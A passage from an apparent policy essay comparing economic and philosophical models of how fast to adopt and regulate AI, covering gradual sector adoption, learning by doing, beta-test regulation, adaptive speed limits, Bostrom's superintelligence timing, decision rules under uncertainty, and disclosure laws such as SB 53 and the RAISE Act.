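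In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using AI can't switch back to the old technology, and that damage ranges evenly from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. The new technology grows at either 2.6% or 3.8% a year, based on a forecast of what AI and other automation might add to American growth. They set the probability of disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. Under these assumptions, society should take about 40 years to adopt AI in every sector if the new technology grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

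Rearranging the adoption condition gives a damage threshold, *L*. A sector should adopt AI if its δ is below

*L* = 1 + (ρ − *g*) × [(1 − *O*/*N*)/(μλη) − (*O*/*N*)/(ρ − *h*)].

The two technologies start out equally good. After 40 years of growth at 2.6%, the old one produces 0.787 times as much as the new one. The product μλη is 0.0327 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.00082. The threshold is therefore 1 + 0.014 × (261 − 39), or about 4.1, so a sector should adopt AI unless the damage would exceed 4.1 times the sector's output.

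| Quiet years so far | Growth of the new technology | Chance that a disaster is coming | Damage threshold | Sectors that should use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6% | 8.4% | 1.13 | 3% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 8.4% | 1.22 | 5% |
| 40 | 2.6% | 3.3% | 4.10 | 78% |
| 40 | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.21 | 30% |

Adoption is this slow partly because the model starts both technologies at the same quality, so an early delay gives up very little. By the same formula, the first sectors should adopt the slower-growing technology after about 18 years, or after about three if it began with a 20% lead in output.

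The model also cannot account for warnings short of a disaster, because μ can only fall until a disaster strikes. The break-in at Hugging Face was not a disaster in this sense, but it should presumably have raised μ, which would be a reason for sectors that had not yet adopted AI to wait longer.

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier, at around year 9, because its advantage builds up sooner. But it falls behind after about year 22, mainly because damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4%, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows forever at 2.6% has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about $71. If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is $500. By year 40, the yearly gain from the faster technology is about 2.4 times as large, as a share of its output, but permanent damage from it counts seven times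 as much. Fast growth also puts more of the benefits far in the future, so a delay of a few years gives up a smaller share of them.

This result is sensitive to the discount rate. The $500 is so large only because 3.8% is very close to that rate. At a discount rate of 5%, the same formula gives full adoption after about 36 years for the slower technology and about 32 for the faster one, so faster growth no longer delays adoption.

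The result also requires damage to be larger than a sector's output and to grow with the technology. The working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), used the same numbers but emphasized the size of the damage less. The published article states the size condition in its summary and corrects an inequality in the result about when adoption accelerates. It also brings into the main text a result for sectors where damage would be smaller than output. In those sectors, faster growth means faster adoption, though adoption should still be gradual.

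In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model damage that stays constant as AI improves, and find that faster growth again speeds up adoption. They think damage that grows as AI improves better describes most feared harms, since an AI that writes better also writes better disinformation. This is convincing for disinformation and cyberattacks, but less so for a biased hiring tool, which could do less harm as it improves.

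### Which sectors should wait

Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, a company whose use of AI would do damage worth four times its output considers only half of that damage. Under the threshold formula, every sector would then be using the slower-growing technology by about year 31 instead of year 43, and the faster-growing one by about year 40 instead of year 59.

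A government could correct this by taxing each sector's use of AI by the expected damage that its companies ignore. It would need to know a lot about each sector to set these taxes. A single tax rate for all sectors is simpler, but it can't change the order in which they adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media platforms, which might profit from AI disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. At any uniform rate, these platforms would be among the first to adopt AI, although they should be among the last.

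For such cases they propose a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors below a chosen level of potential damage may use AI freely and the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox of this kind does better than no regulation as long as companies ignore part of the damage in every sector. A sandbox combined with a uniform tax generally does better still. They see this as support for the EU AI Act's separate treatment of high-risk uses, but add that governments should update such rules as AI improves and people learn more.

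### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about how people learn. Society chooses how much AI to use in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* per period. With probability μ, AI is harmful and full use also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the amount of use, so a society that uses a harmful AI at 30% of full scale has a 30% chance of finding out. The second period counts β times as much as the first.

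Suppose that society can give AI up if it proves harmful. Full use at the start is worth *b* − μ*d* on average in the first period. It also settles whether AI is harmful, so society will keep using AI only if it is safe, which adds β(1 − μ)*b*. Adoption is worthwhile if the total is positive, which means

μ < (1 + β)*b*/(*d* + β*b*).

For example, let *b* be 1, *d* be 4 and β be 0.9. A society that could learn nothing should adopt AI only if μ is below 25%. Learning by doing raises the limit to 39%. If μ is between 25% and 39%, society should accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe.

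If society can't give AI up, it has to balance what it learns against damage that it will be unable to stop. Full use is then best only if μ is below about 15%. From there up to about 29%, the best amount in the first period is

*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − μ*d*)/(2βμ(*d* − *b*)),

and above 29% society should not adopt AI at all. (These formulas follow from the model's assumptions. The January 2024 version of the paper prints slightly different ones, and its method would put the last limit at 33%, which overlooks that never adopting would by then be better.)

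Gans compares this with learning by waiting, which he calls lab learning. The table shows how much AI society should use in the first period of the same example, given a 50% chance that a laboratory discovers the harm if it exists.

| How society learns | Can give AI up, μ = 20% | Can give AI up, μ = 27% | Can't give AI up, μ = 20% | Can't give AI up, μ = 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
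| By doing | 100% | 100% | 69% | 45% |
| In the laboratory | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If society can give AI up after adopting it, learning by doing is a reason to start at once. If it can't, learning by doing makes optimists more cautious and pessimists less so. A fairly optimistic society should still hold back somewhat in the irreversible case, so *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary for general readers, goes too far when it concludes that there is no reason to delay if people can learn only from real use. The abstract of the published version, Gans (2025), is more qualified. It says that learning by doing "generally favours acceleration", and that the case is stronger if adoption is reversible.

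Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way in use as they did in testing, as many drugs do, but less well when the effect depends on how people respond. A chatbot might discourage students by making essays easy to fake, or help them as a personal tutor, and a short trial may not show which effect is stronger. The research on flattering chatbots supports this, since longer use seems to matter more than a single conversation.

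In Gans's model, one period of full use shows whether AI is harmful, but real use can be slow to reveal harm, as it was with leaded petrol. If AI's harms appear that slowly, adopting it quickly would expose more people to them, and we would still learn little for years.

The reversible case also assumes that the damage stops once people stop using AI. Gans has in mind lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity, not catastrophes. A dangerous model that anyone can download is closer to the irreversible case.

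In an article for a general audience, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms early enough to limit them. This advice is more cautious than the reversible version of his model, in which society should either adopt AI fully or not at all. Small experiments make the most sense if they can reveal a lot.

### Testing before release

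*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models beta tests, in which a developer releases an AI system to a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. A test with *n* users produces useful information with probability (*n*/κ)ᵃ, where κ is the number of users that would make it certain and *a* is less than 1. The smaller *a* is, the more likely a small test is to succeed. If *a* is 0.5, a test with a quarter of κ users has a 50% chance of success. If *a* is 0.1, a test with only 1% of κ users has a 63% chance.

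A developer in the model tests its riskiest systems voluntarily, because it suffers some of the harm they cause. But it ignores the harm to everyone else and is usually more optimistic than society about the risks. It therefore releases some systems that it should test first, and tests others on too many people. Its choices are even further from what is best for society if users also overlook harm to themselves, because the developer can then charge them more for a harmful system.

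Economists usually recommend taxing a company for the harm it does to others. An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), shows in detail why this fails for AI. If a tax depends on the harm that actually occurs, a developer who is sure that its system is safe expects to pay nothing and releases it anyway. A tax on expected harm could work in principle, but the right rate depends on what each developer believes. Developers would have a reason to exaggerate their worries, because that would lower their tax.

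In the solution's first stage, the regulator either allows immediate general release or limits the developer to a test with a set number of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and so will want to test on as many people as the limit allows. The policy also works when the harm would be more than the company could pay, which makes taxes and lawsuits less effective.

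"Regulatory sandbox" more commonly refers to a similar method that financial regulators already use, in which a company tests a product on a limited number of customers under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. A sandbox in Acemoglu and Lensman's sense instead keeps whole sectors waiting until a set date.

Guerreiro and colleagues recall that people often doubted that companies would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos in April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing. This is a good example of the behaviour the researchers predicted, though their model also implies that voluntary tests will tend to be too large.

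The models assume that a release can be reversed and that the harm from a test depends on how many people use the system. Both assumptions fit AI agents badly. The prototype involved in the break-in at Hugging Face had no public users yet. A regulator would have to limit what such agents can access, as well as how many customers can use them.

### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. At each date, a company chooses a level for its technology, which could represent how widely it deploys AI or how advanced that AI is. It can raise the level but never lower it. The company learns as the level rises and as time passes, and it may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because it ignores some of the harm or because it captures an unusually large share of the gains.

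An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far the technology may have advanced by each date. The regulator sets each cap using what it has learned so far, both from the passage of time and from the technology's growth. The company may do as it likes below the cap but may not go above it. The cap follows the path that the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. For example, a regulator might let a company triple the number of agents it runs each year, but stop raising the cap if an incident suggests that the agents are dangerous. (Unlike a driver, a company that has been going slowly may jump straight to the cap.)

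The paper's first theorem is that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. The first of the proof's two parts considers the possibility that the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case the regulator can't do better than steer the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that.

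The other part of the proof is that a speed limit never does worse than the regulator's own path. If the company always goes up to the cap, it follows that path. If it stays below, it must see a benefit in going slower, perhaps because it has private bad news or wants to wait a year to learn more. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, any reason it has to slow down is an even stronger reason for society to want it to.

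The cap guarantees protection against the worst case, but it applies even to a company that has good private evidence that its technology is safe. Society therefore gives up some benefits that a better-informed regulator would have allowed.

The second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. Any other policy with the same guarantee must have the same cap, must not penalise the company for reaching it, and can differ only in the payments it sets below the cap. It might, for instance, make it cheaper to go faster. Once the company was partway to the cap, the regulator would do better to cancel that incentive, because without it the company would be readier to stop early on bad news.

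This result is useful if companies are to prepare for rules, but it shows only that the regulator has no reason to change course. Regulators also give in to pressure or neglect their rules. The EU's compute threshold was meant to be adaptive too, but it is effectively fixed if nobody updates it.

### Buying time for institutions

So far, slowing down has helped only because people learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider an extension in which it also gives society time to reduce the harm, for instance by building institutions, passing laws or doing safety research. A dangerous technology can then become safe, though the rate at which this happens may be lower when the technology is at a higher level, because large-scale harm is harder to manage. Both theorems still hold, but the regulator has to recalculate the cap.

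Suppose, using invented rates, that society has a 5% chance each year of making a dangerous technology safe while it is used on a small scale, and a 2% chance once it is used on a large scale. The chance that the technology is still dangerous after ten years is 60% if its use stayed small throughout and 82% if its use was large throughout. This is close to the argument that an unprepared society needs more time, and it gives a reason to go slowly even if nobody expects to learn anything new about the risks.

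Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems now looks premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They do not claim that governments should already have imposed a limit. They were writing in June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, which did too little damage to prove them wrong but made their argument harder to defend.

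### Comparing the four

| | What people learn, and how | What is irreversible | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Whether a disaster is coming, from time alone | Use of AI in about half of the sectors that adopt it | Adopt gradually, and keep the most dangerous sectors waiting |
| Gans | Whether AI is harmful, from using it | Nothing in one version, all use in the other | Start at once if reversible, otherwise start partway unless the risk is very low or high |
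| Guerreiro and colleagues | How harmful a system is, from a limited test | Nothing | Require tests of risky systems, then approve or withdraw them |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Whether the technology is good or bad, from both time and growth | Every increase in the technology's level | Cap the level at each date and adjust the cap as evidence arrives |

The recommendations suit different systems, so they conflict less than they seem to. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can withdraw it, and people learn about its effects mainly by using it, so trials followed by approval make sense. Waiting, or a cap that rises slowly, makes more sense for a model that can find weaknesses in other companies' computers, because it may do irreversible harm and researchers can learn a good deal about it in a laboratory.

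All four models assume a well-informed regulator, who must know which sectors could do the most damage, see the results of a test, or observe how far a company has scaled up its technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the least, since their regulator can know less than the company but must still value the benefits and harms correctly. Companies have reasons to hide or distort what they know, as Callander and Li's model of self-interested advice shows. The results also depend on how much society dislikes risk. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society cares only about average outcomes, and they acknowledge that the economist Charles Jones has shown how much attitudes to risk matter.

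None of the models includes a rival country. Guerreiro and colleagues write that harm across borders makes international cooperation essential, and their 2026 version cites work by Lian and Schaab on how competition between countries affects regulation. Competition could weaken the case for waiting, because a country that holds back while others go ahead gives up benefits and may still suffer from a disaster that starts elsewhere. But it could also make waiting more attractive. If people learn by doing, a country can let its neighbours adopt AI first and learn from their mistakes, although this doesn't work if every country waits.

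### Preparedness in the models

The models largely leave out whether society will be ready. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people in year 40 know more about the risk than they did at the start but are no better at dealing with it. Guerreiro and colleagues remark that electricity spread slowly enough for safety codes and licensing to develop, while AI is spreading faster than regulation, but their calculations leave this out. Gans considers investment in reducing harm, such as better cybersecurity or a time-stamped archive to expose faked records. If people can stop using AI, such investment makes learning by doing less valuable, because there is less harm left to discover and avoid.

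Koh and Sanguanmoo include preparedness directly, but in their extension it improves by itself over time. Real institutions improve only if someone works on them, and a government could delay adoption for ten years and do nothing to prepare. If Vallor is right about moral deskilling, society might even become less prepared during the delay.

Acemoglu and Lensman's threshold formula can give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that reform cuts the share of sectors that can't switch back from 50% to 25%, because hospitals and schools keep staff who can work without AI. With the slower-growing technology, 22% of sectors should then use AI by year 20, instead of 3%, so preparing for AI would let society benefit from it sooner. If people lose their old skills and that share rises to 75%, only 47% of sectors should use AI by year 40, instead of 78%.

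## Whose losses count, and what to do when probabilities are unknown

Suppose two governments agree that launching a superintelligence today would carry a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that safety research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field. A government that counts only people alive today might sensibly launch after eight months, while one that also counts everyone who might live later might sensibly wait more than a century.

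### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates the shorter wait using a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts future generations, whose birth depends on the choice.

Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether to launch superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison because doing nothing isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a well-behaved superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

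The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability *x*, and the only alternative is never to launch, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

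which is true if *x* is below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3%. The startling figure therefore comes mostly from an assumption about medicine.

### Why the waits are usually short

Society can also postpone a launch while researchers make it safer. On the two governments' figures, the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so another year of research lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But at current death rates 2.5% of people die during that year, and four in five of them would have survived a launch. Waiting a year therefore also loses about 2% of people who would have survived, which means the best time to launch is soon.

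Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom's formula for the best delay implies that society should launch once the risk is down to

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and *r* = 0.105 (a fall of 10% a year), *P* is about 19%. The starting risk affects how long society has to wait to reach *P*, but not *P* itself.

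| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

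Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate. If researchers make very fast progress, they soon finish most of the work, and if progress is very slow, people die waiting for little benefit.

Even people who care only about the living and agree on the facts about AI can disagree about when to launch it. In the table, if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, they should launch immediately. If they value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, they should wait 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, they should again launch immediately. And if extra years are worth somewhat less to someone who already has many, the wait becomes 4.4 years.

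Bostrom finds that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. People who think that about seventy years is a full life should prefer a later launch. Bostrom suspects that they consider this a full life because of the frailty and loneliness of old age today, which superintelligence might remove.

### Moving fast and then pausing

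Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% a year until the system exists. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before returning to 5%. The risk therefore nearly halves in the first sixteen months after the system exists.

If such a system is five years away and the risk today is 20%, the best policy in the model is to pause for about nine months once the system exists. If society could also choose how soon to build the system, the best policy would be to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models safety tests, which let society launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad.

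Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, writes that critics might compare timing a pause to catching a falling knife (Clark, in *Import AI 445*). Pausing too early gains little, and pausing too late misses the chance. The plan to pause also assumes that a system does no harm while researchers study it, and the break-in at Hugging Face makes that doubtful.

Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because real pauses can backfire. If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may reject a later pause that they need. A pause that exempts national security could move AI work into the military, where outsiders would see less of it.

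### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered the impersonal view. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support about 10¹⁰ people. On these figures, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay loses only a small fraction of the possible lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of just one billion years is 10 million.

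The second government can apply this to its own figures. If humanity could last a billion years, a year's delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by more than one in a billion. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, each further year of delay is worthwhile for about 160 years. That calculation ignores other threats to humanity. If these carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence could remove them, the best wait would be about 29 years.

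The 2026 paper departs less from *Astronomical Waste* than it seems to. The earlier paper already said that someone with a person-affecting view should care about speed as well as safety, because people alive now will benefit only if the technology arrives before they die.

### Objections to the 2026 paper

Most critics object to leaving out future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper as a reason to rush. He thinks Bostrom can't avoid responsibility by saying he only worked out what one moral view implies, because Bostrom chose which view to publish on first. Other critics point out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on faint hopes of immortality.

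In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can learn something by studying the parts separately. He added that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. That is true of their budgets, but governments also plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and few politicians would be indifferent to the end of humanity.

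Even a little concern for future people makes the optimal wait before launch considerably longer. A commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, their wait grows from eight months to 11 years. They would still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. This seems to me the most damaging result for the case for speed, because it holds even with all of the paper's optimistic assumptions about medicine.

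Another objection is that a count of life-years leaves out what many living people want, which includes their children being happy and the world not ending. Bostrom answers that people also want their parents to live, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out. This reply doesn't cover the wish that humanity should continue. Haggstrom also complains that the paper does not mention consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. Bostrom replies that an analysis of an operation's odds is useful even though the patient decides whether to have it. The comparison is weaker for a launch, because a few developers might decide for everyone.

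Under the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is also equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the rest. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replies that killing people deliberately may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that his first calculation was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

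In Bostrom's basic model, a launch leads to either death for everyone or long life for everyone. The model leaves out worlds in which a few people control superintelligence and keep the rest in servitude, or in which only the rich get the new medicine. Bostrom does consider better medicine without superintelligence, and agrees that it would justify waiting longer.

### Growth against extinction

If AI makes people richer without making them live longer, the acceptable risk depends on how much they value extra wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. In his model, society can stop using AI at any time and keep its gains, and a year of life is initially worth six times a person's annual consumption.

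As people get richer, the value of another year of life rises relative to their consumption. In Jones's model, society should stop when this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10%/1% = 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the curvature of utility).

| Value of each doubling of consumption | Best time to use AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
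|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last (γ = 1) | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half the last (γ = 2) | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter of the last (γ = 3) | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

For example, when γ is 1 the ratio is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4, after 40 years of growth at 10%. When γ is 2 the ratio is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. If the yearly risk were 2%, society should stop at a ratio of 5. The ratio is already 6, so society should never start, whatever the value of γ.

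Longer lives would justify more risk than higher incomes would. With γ at 2, even unlimited wealth would raise a person's well-being by only a sixth, so it could not justify a one-off risk of extinction above about 14%. Doubling everyone's remaining years at today's standard of living would justify a risk of up to 50%. Jones likewise finds that society should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality. Someone who expects AI mainly to raise incomes should therefore be far more cautious than Bostrom's patient, even if both think AI is equally dangerous.

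### Surviving with the wrong values

A society can also survive but go permanently wrong. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns of value lock-in, in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. One of his examples is China, where many schools of thought competed until the Han dynasty adopted Confucianism, which then dominated official life for most of the next two thousand years. Confucianism eventually lost that position because regimes fall and people change their minds, but AI might prevent both. Developers can copy an AI system exactly and keep the copies running, so a regime whose officials and soldiers were AI systems could enforce its founder's values long after the founder died.

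MacAskill doesn't think moral progress is inevitable. He argues that slavery might not have been abolished without particular campaigners. If people in 1700 had built powerful AI and trained it to uphold the morality of their day, slavery might never have ended. People today presumably have moral blind spots too, though they can't identify them.

This is a reason for an unprepared society not to rush, since whoever controls the first powerful systems might fix their own values in place before others can object. It is also a reason not to write today's morality into rules that are hard to change, as the state laws on AI personhood may do. The first danger is greater, because perhaps nobody could overrule an army of AI systems, whereas Utah's legislature can repeal a statute. A rule would become almost as dangerous if developers had to build it into every powerful model.

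MacAskill admits that keeping values open to change may, paradoxically, require a society to lock in a few institutions, such as free speech. But a rule that protects people's freedom to argue about morality is much less likely to preserve a mistake than one that settles moral questions for them.

### The precautionary principle

All these calculations require a probability of disaster, and nobody has a well-founded one for superintelligence. The precautionary principle is the best-known guide for such cases. Governments adopted a version of it at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

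The Rio version of the precautionary principle removes one common excuse for delay, but it doesn't determine which early measures are worth taking. Under a stronger version, the Wingspread Statement of 1998, an AI developer would have to show that a system was safe before releasing it, so waiting for evidence of harm would be unacceptable.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because there are risks on all sides. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe may let patients die for lack of it. Similarly, legislators can't prove that an early AI law will do no serious harm. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

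### Maximin

Maximin is a more exact rule that needs no probabilities. A decision-maker who follows it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example used earlier for the threshold formula, the worst outcome of acting early is a needless rule that nobody repeals, a loss of 110 units. The worst outcome of waiting is serious harm that becomes entrenched, a loss of 1,020. A decision-maker using maximin would therefore act early even if the chance of serious harm were one in a million, while one using the formula would wait whenever that chance was below 21%.

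Sunstein, in *Maximin* (2020), calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for most regulation but defends it in limited cases. When the worst case is so likely or so bad that preventing it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, maximin gives the same answer. The rule matters more when regulators can't assign probabilities at all. Even then, Sunstein is wary of using it if preventing the worst case would be very expensive or would mean giving up enormous benefits, which he calls "miracles".

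Superintelligence might be such a miracle. The next table gives the average person's remaining years in Bostrom's simplest model.

| | A launch would fail | A launch would succeed | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Launch now** | 0 | 1,400 | 0 |
| **Never launch** | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Maximin rules out launching, however small the risk. By the same logic, a heart patient with a few months to live should refuse an operation that almost always succeeds. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would limit maximin to cases where people care little about gains above the minimum they can secure. The heart patient cares a great deal about such gains, and so do people who hope AI will cure them. Someone content with a normal lifespan who mainly wants humanity to continue fits Gardiner's condition better.

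### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule that also counts missed benefits. Regret is the gap between what a decision-maker gets and the best they could have got in the same circumstances. Under Savage's rule, called minimax regret, they choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The average person loses 40 years if a launch fails, but loses 1,360 if a launch would have succeeded and never happens, so under this rule the decision-maker should launch. If regret also includes the lives of future generations, a failed launch is far worse, and they should not launch.

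For the two errors in timing, minimax regret and maximin both favour acting early if the rule fully prevents the harm. The largest regret is 110 units for acting early and 1,020 for waiting. If the rule prevents only 5% of the harm, the worst outcome of acting early is 969 units, slightly better than the 1,020 for waiting, so maximin still favours the rule. Minimax regret gives the more sensible answer for such a weak rule, which is to wait, because the largest regret from waiting is the 51 units the rule could have prevented, while the regret from a needless rule is 110.

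Minimax regret has an odd defect, though, because adding an option the legislature won't choose can change how the others rank. Suppose the new option is a total ban on AI that would prevent all the harm but cost 1,000 units if the risk proved slight. With the ban included, the weak rule's largest regret rises to 969 and that of waiting to 1,020. Under this criterion the legislature should now pass the weak rule, even though it has learned nothing new about the rule or about waiting.

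### When both options could end in catastrophe

Acting early has looked fairly safe because its worst outcome was only a costly rule. But more drastic action could risk catastrophe, as waiting does. Bostrom warns that an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a temporary ban might become permanent.

If regulating AI early and waiting could each lead to catastrophe, a strong precautionary principle rules out both and so can't guide the choice. Maximin can't either if the two catastrophes are equally bad. If one is slightly worse, maximin requires avoiding it even if the other is a thousand times more likely. Minimax regret has the same difficulty, since either choice could lead to enormous regret.

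Whether the catastrophes are equally bad depends on whose losses count. Bostrom writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", and for someone who cares only about people alive today, a permanent ban could be about as bad as a failed launch. For someone who also counts future generations, extinction is far worse than a few more lifetimes without new medicine, but a permanent tyranny might be nearly as bad.

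People who face two possible catastrophes therefore have to judge, at least roughly, which is more likely. They may not need to do this for milder measures. A law that requires companies to report dangerous incidents could waste money, but it is very hard to see how it could create a world dictatorship. Precaution can support such a law if it does some good, but it can't support a worldwide ban.

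## Policies meant to reduce both costs

Legislators have options besides a full set of rules or none. They can require companies to disclose what they know, pass rules that take effect or expire automatically, or stop one another from passing rules. Even without a law, companies can slow down and professions can change their habits. Supporters of each measure expect it to reduce either the harm from waiting or the harm from bad rules without adding much to the other.

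### Laws that produce evidence

Companies that say there is too little evidence to regulate them often hold the missing evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make this point in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), and compare the AI industry's demands for proof with those of tobacco and oil companies. They think rules that limit what a company may do need good evidence, but rules that require it to document and disclose its work need much less, because their purpose is to produce evidence.

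In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues urge governments to encourage testing before release, track harm after release, protect outside researchers who test models, and make companies disclose their safety practices. Several of them had also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which calls its approach "trust but verify".

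That approach became the basis of California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The figure for California's penalty comes from the law firm O’Melveny.

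| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Publish one, follow it and review it yearly | The same, but it must describe practices "in detail" |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Risks from using models internally | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
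| Supervision | Existing state agencies | A new office, paid for by developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

These duties lower the cost of waiting if a legislature learns more while it waits. In the earlier example with a 15% chance of serious risk, waiting was better only if the evidence had at least about a 58% chance of settling the question. If that chance is 50% and a disclosure law raises it to 70%, the best choice changes from acting now, at an expected cost of about 72 units, to waiting, at about 58.5. The law is worth having if it costs less than about 14 units, and developers that already write such documents should be able to comply at little expense.

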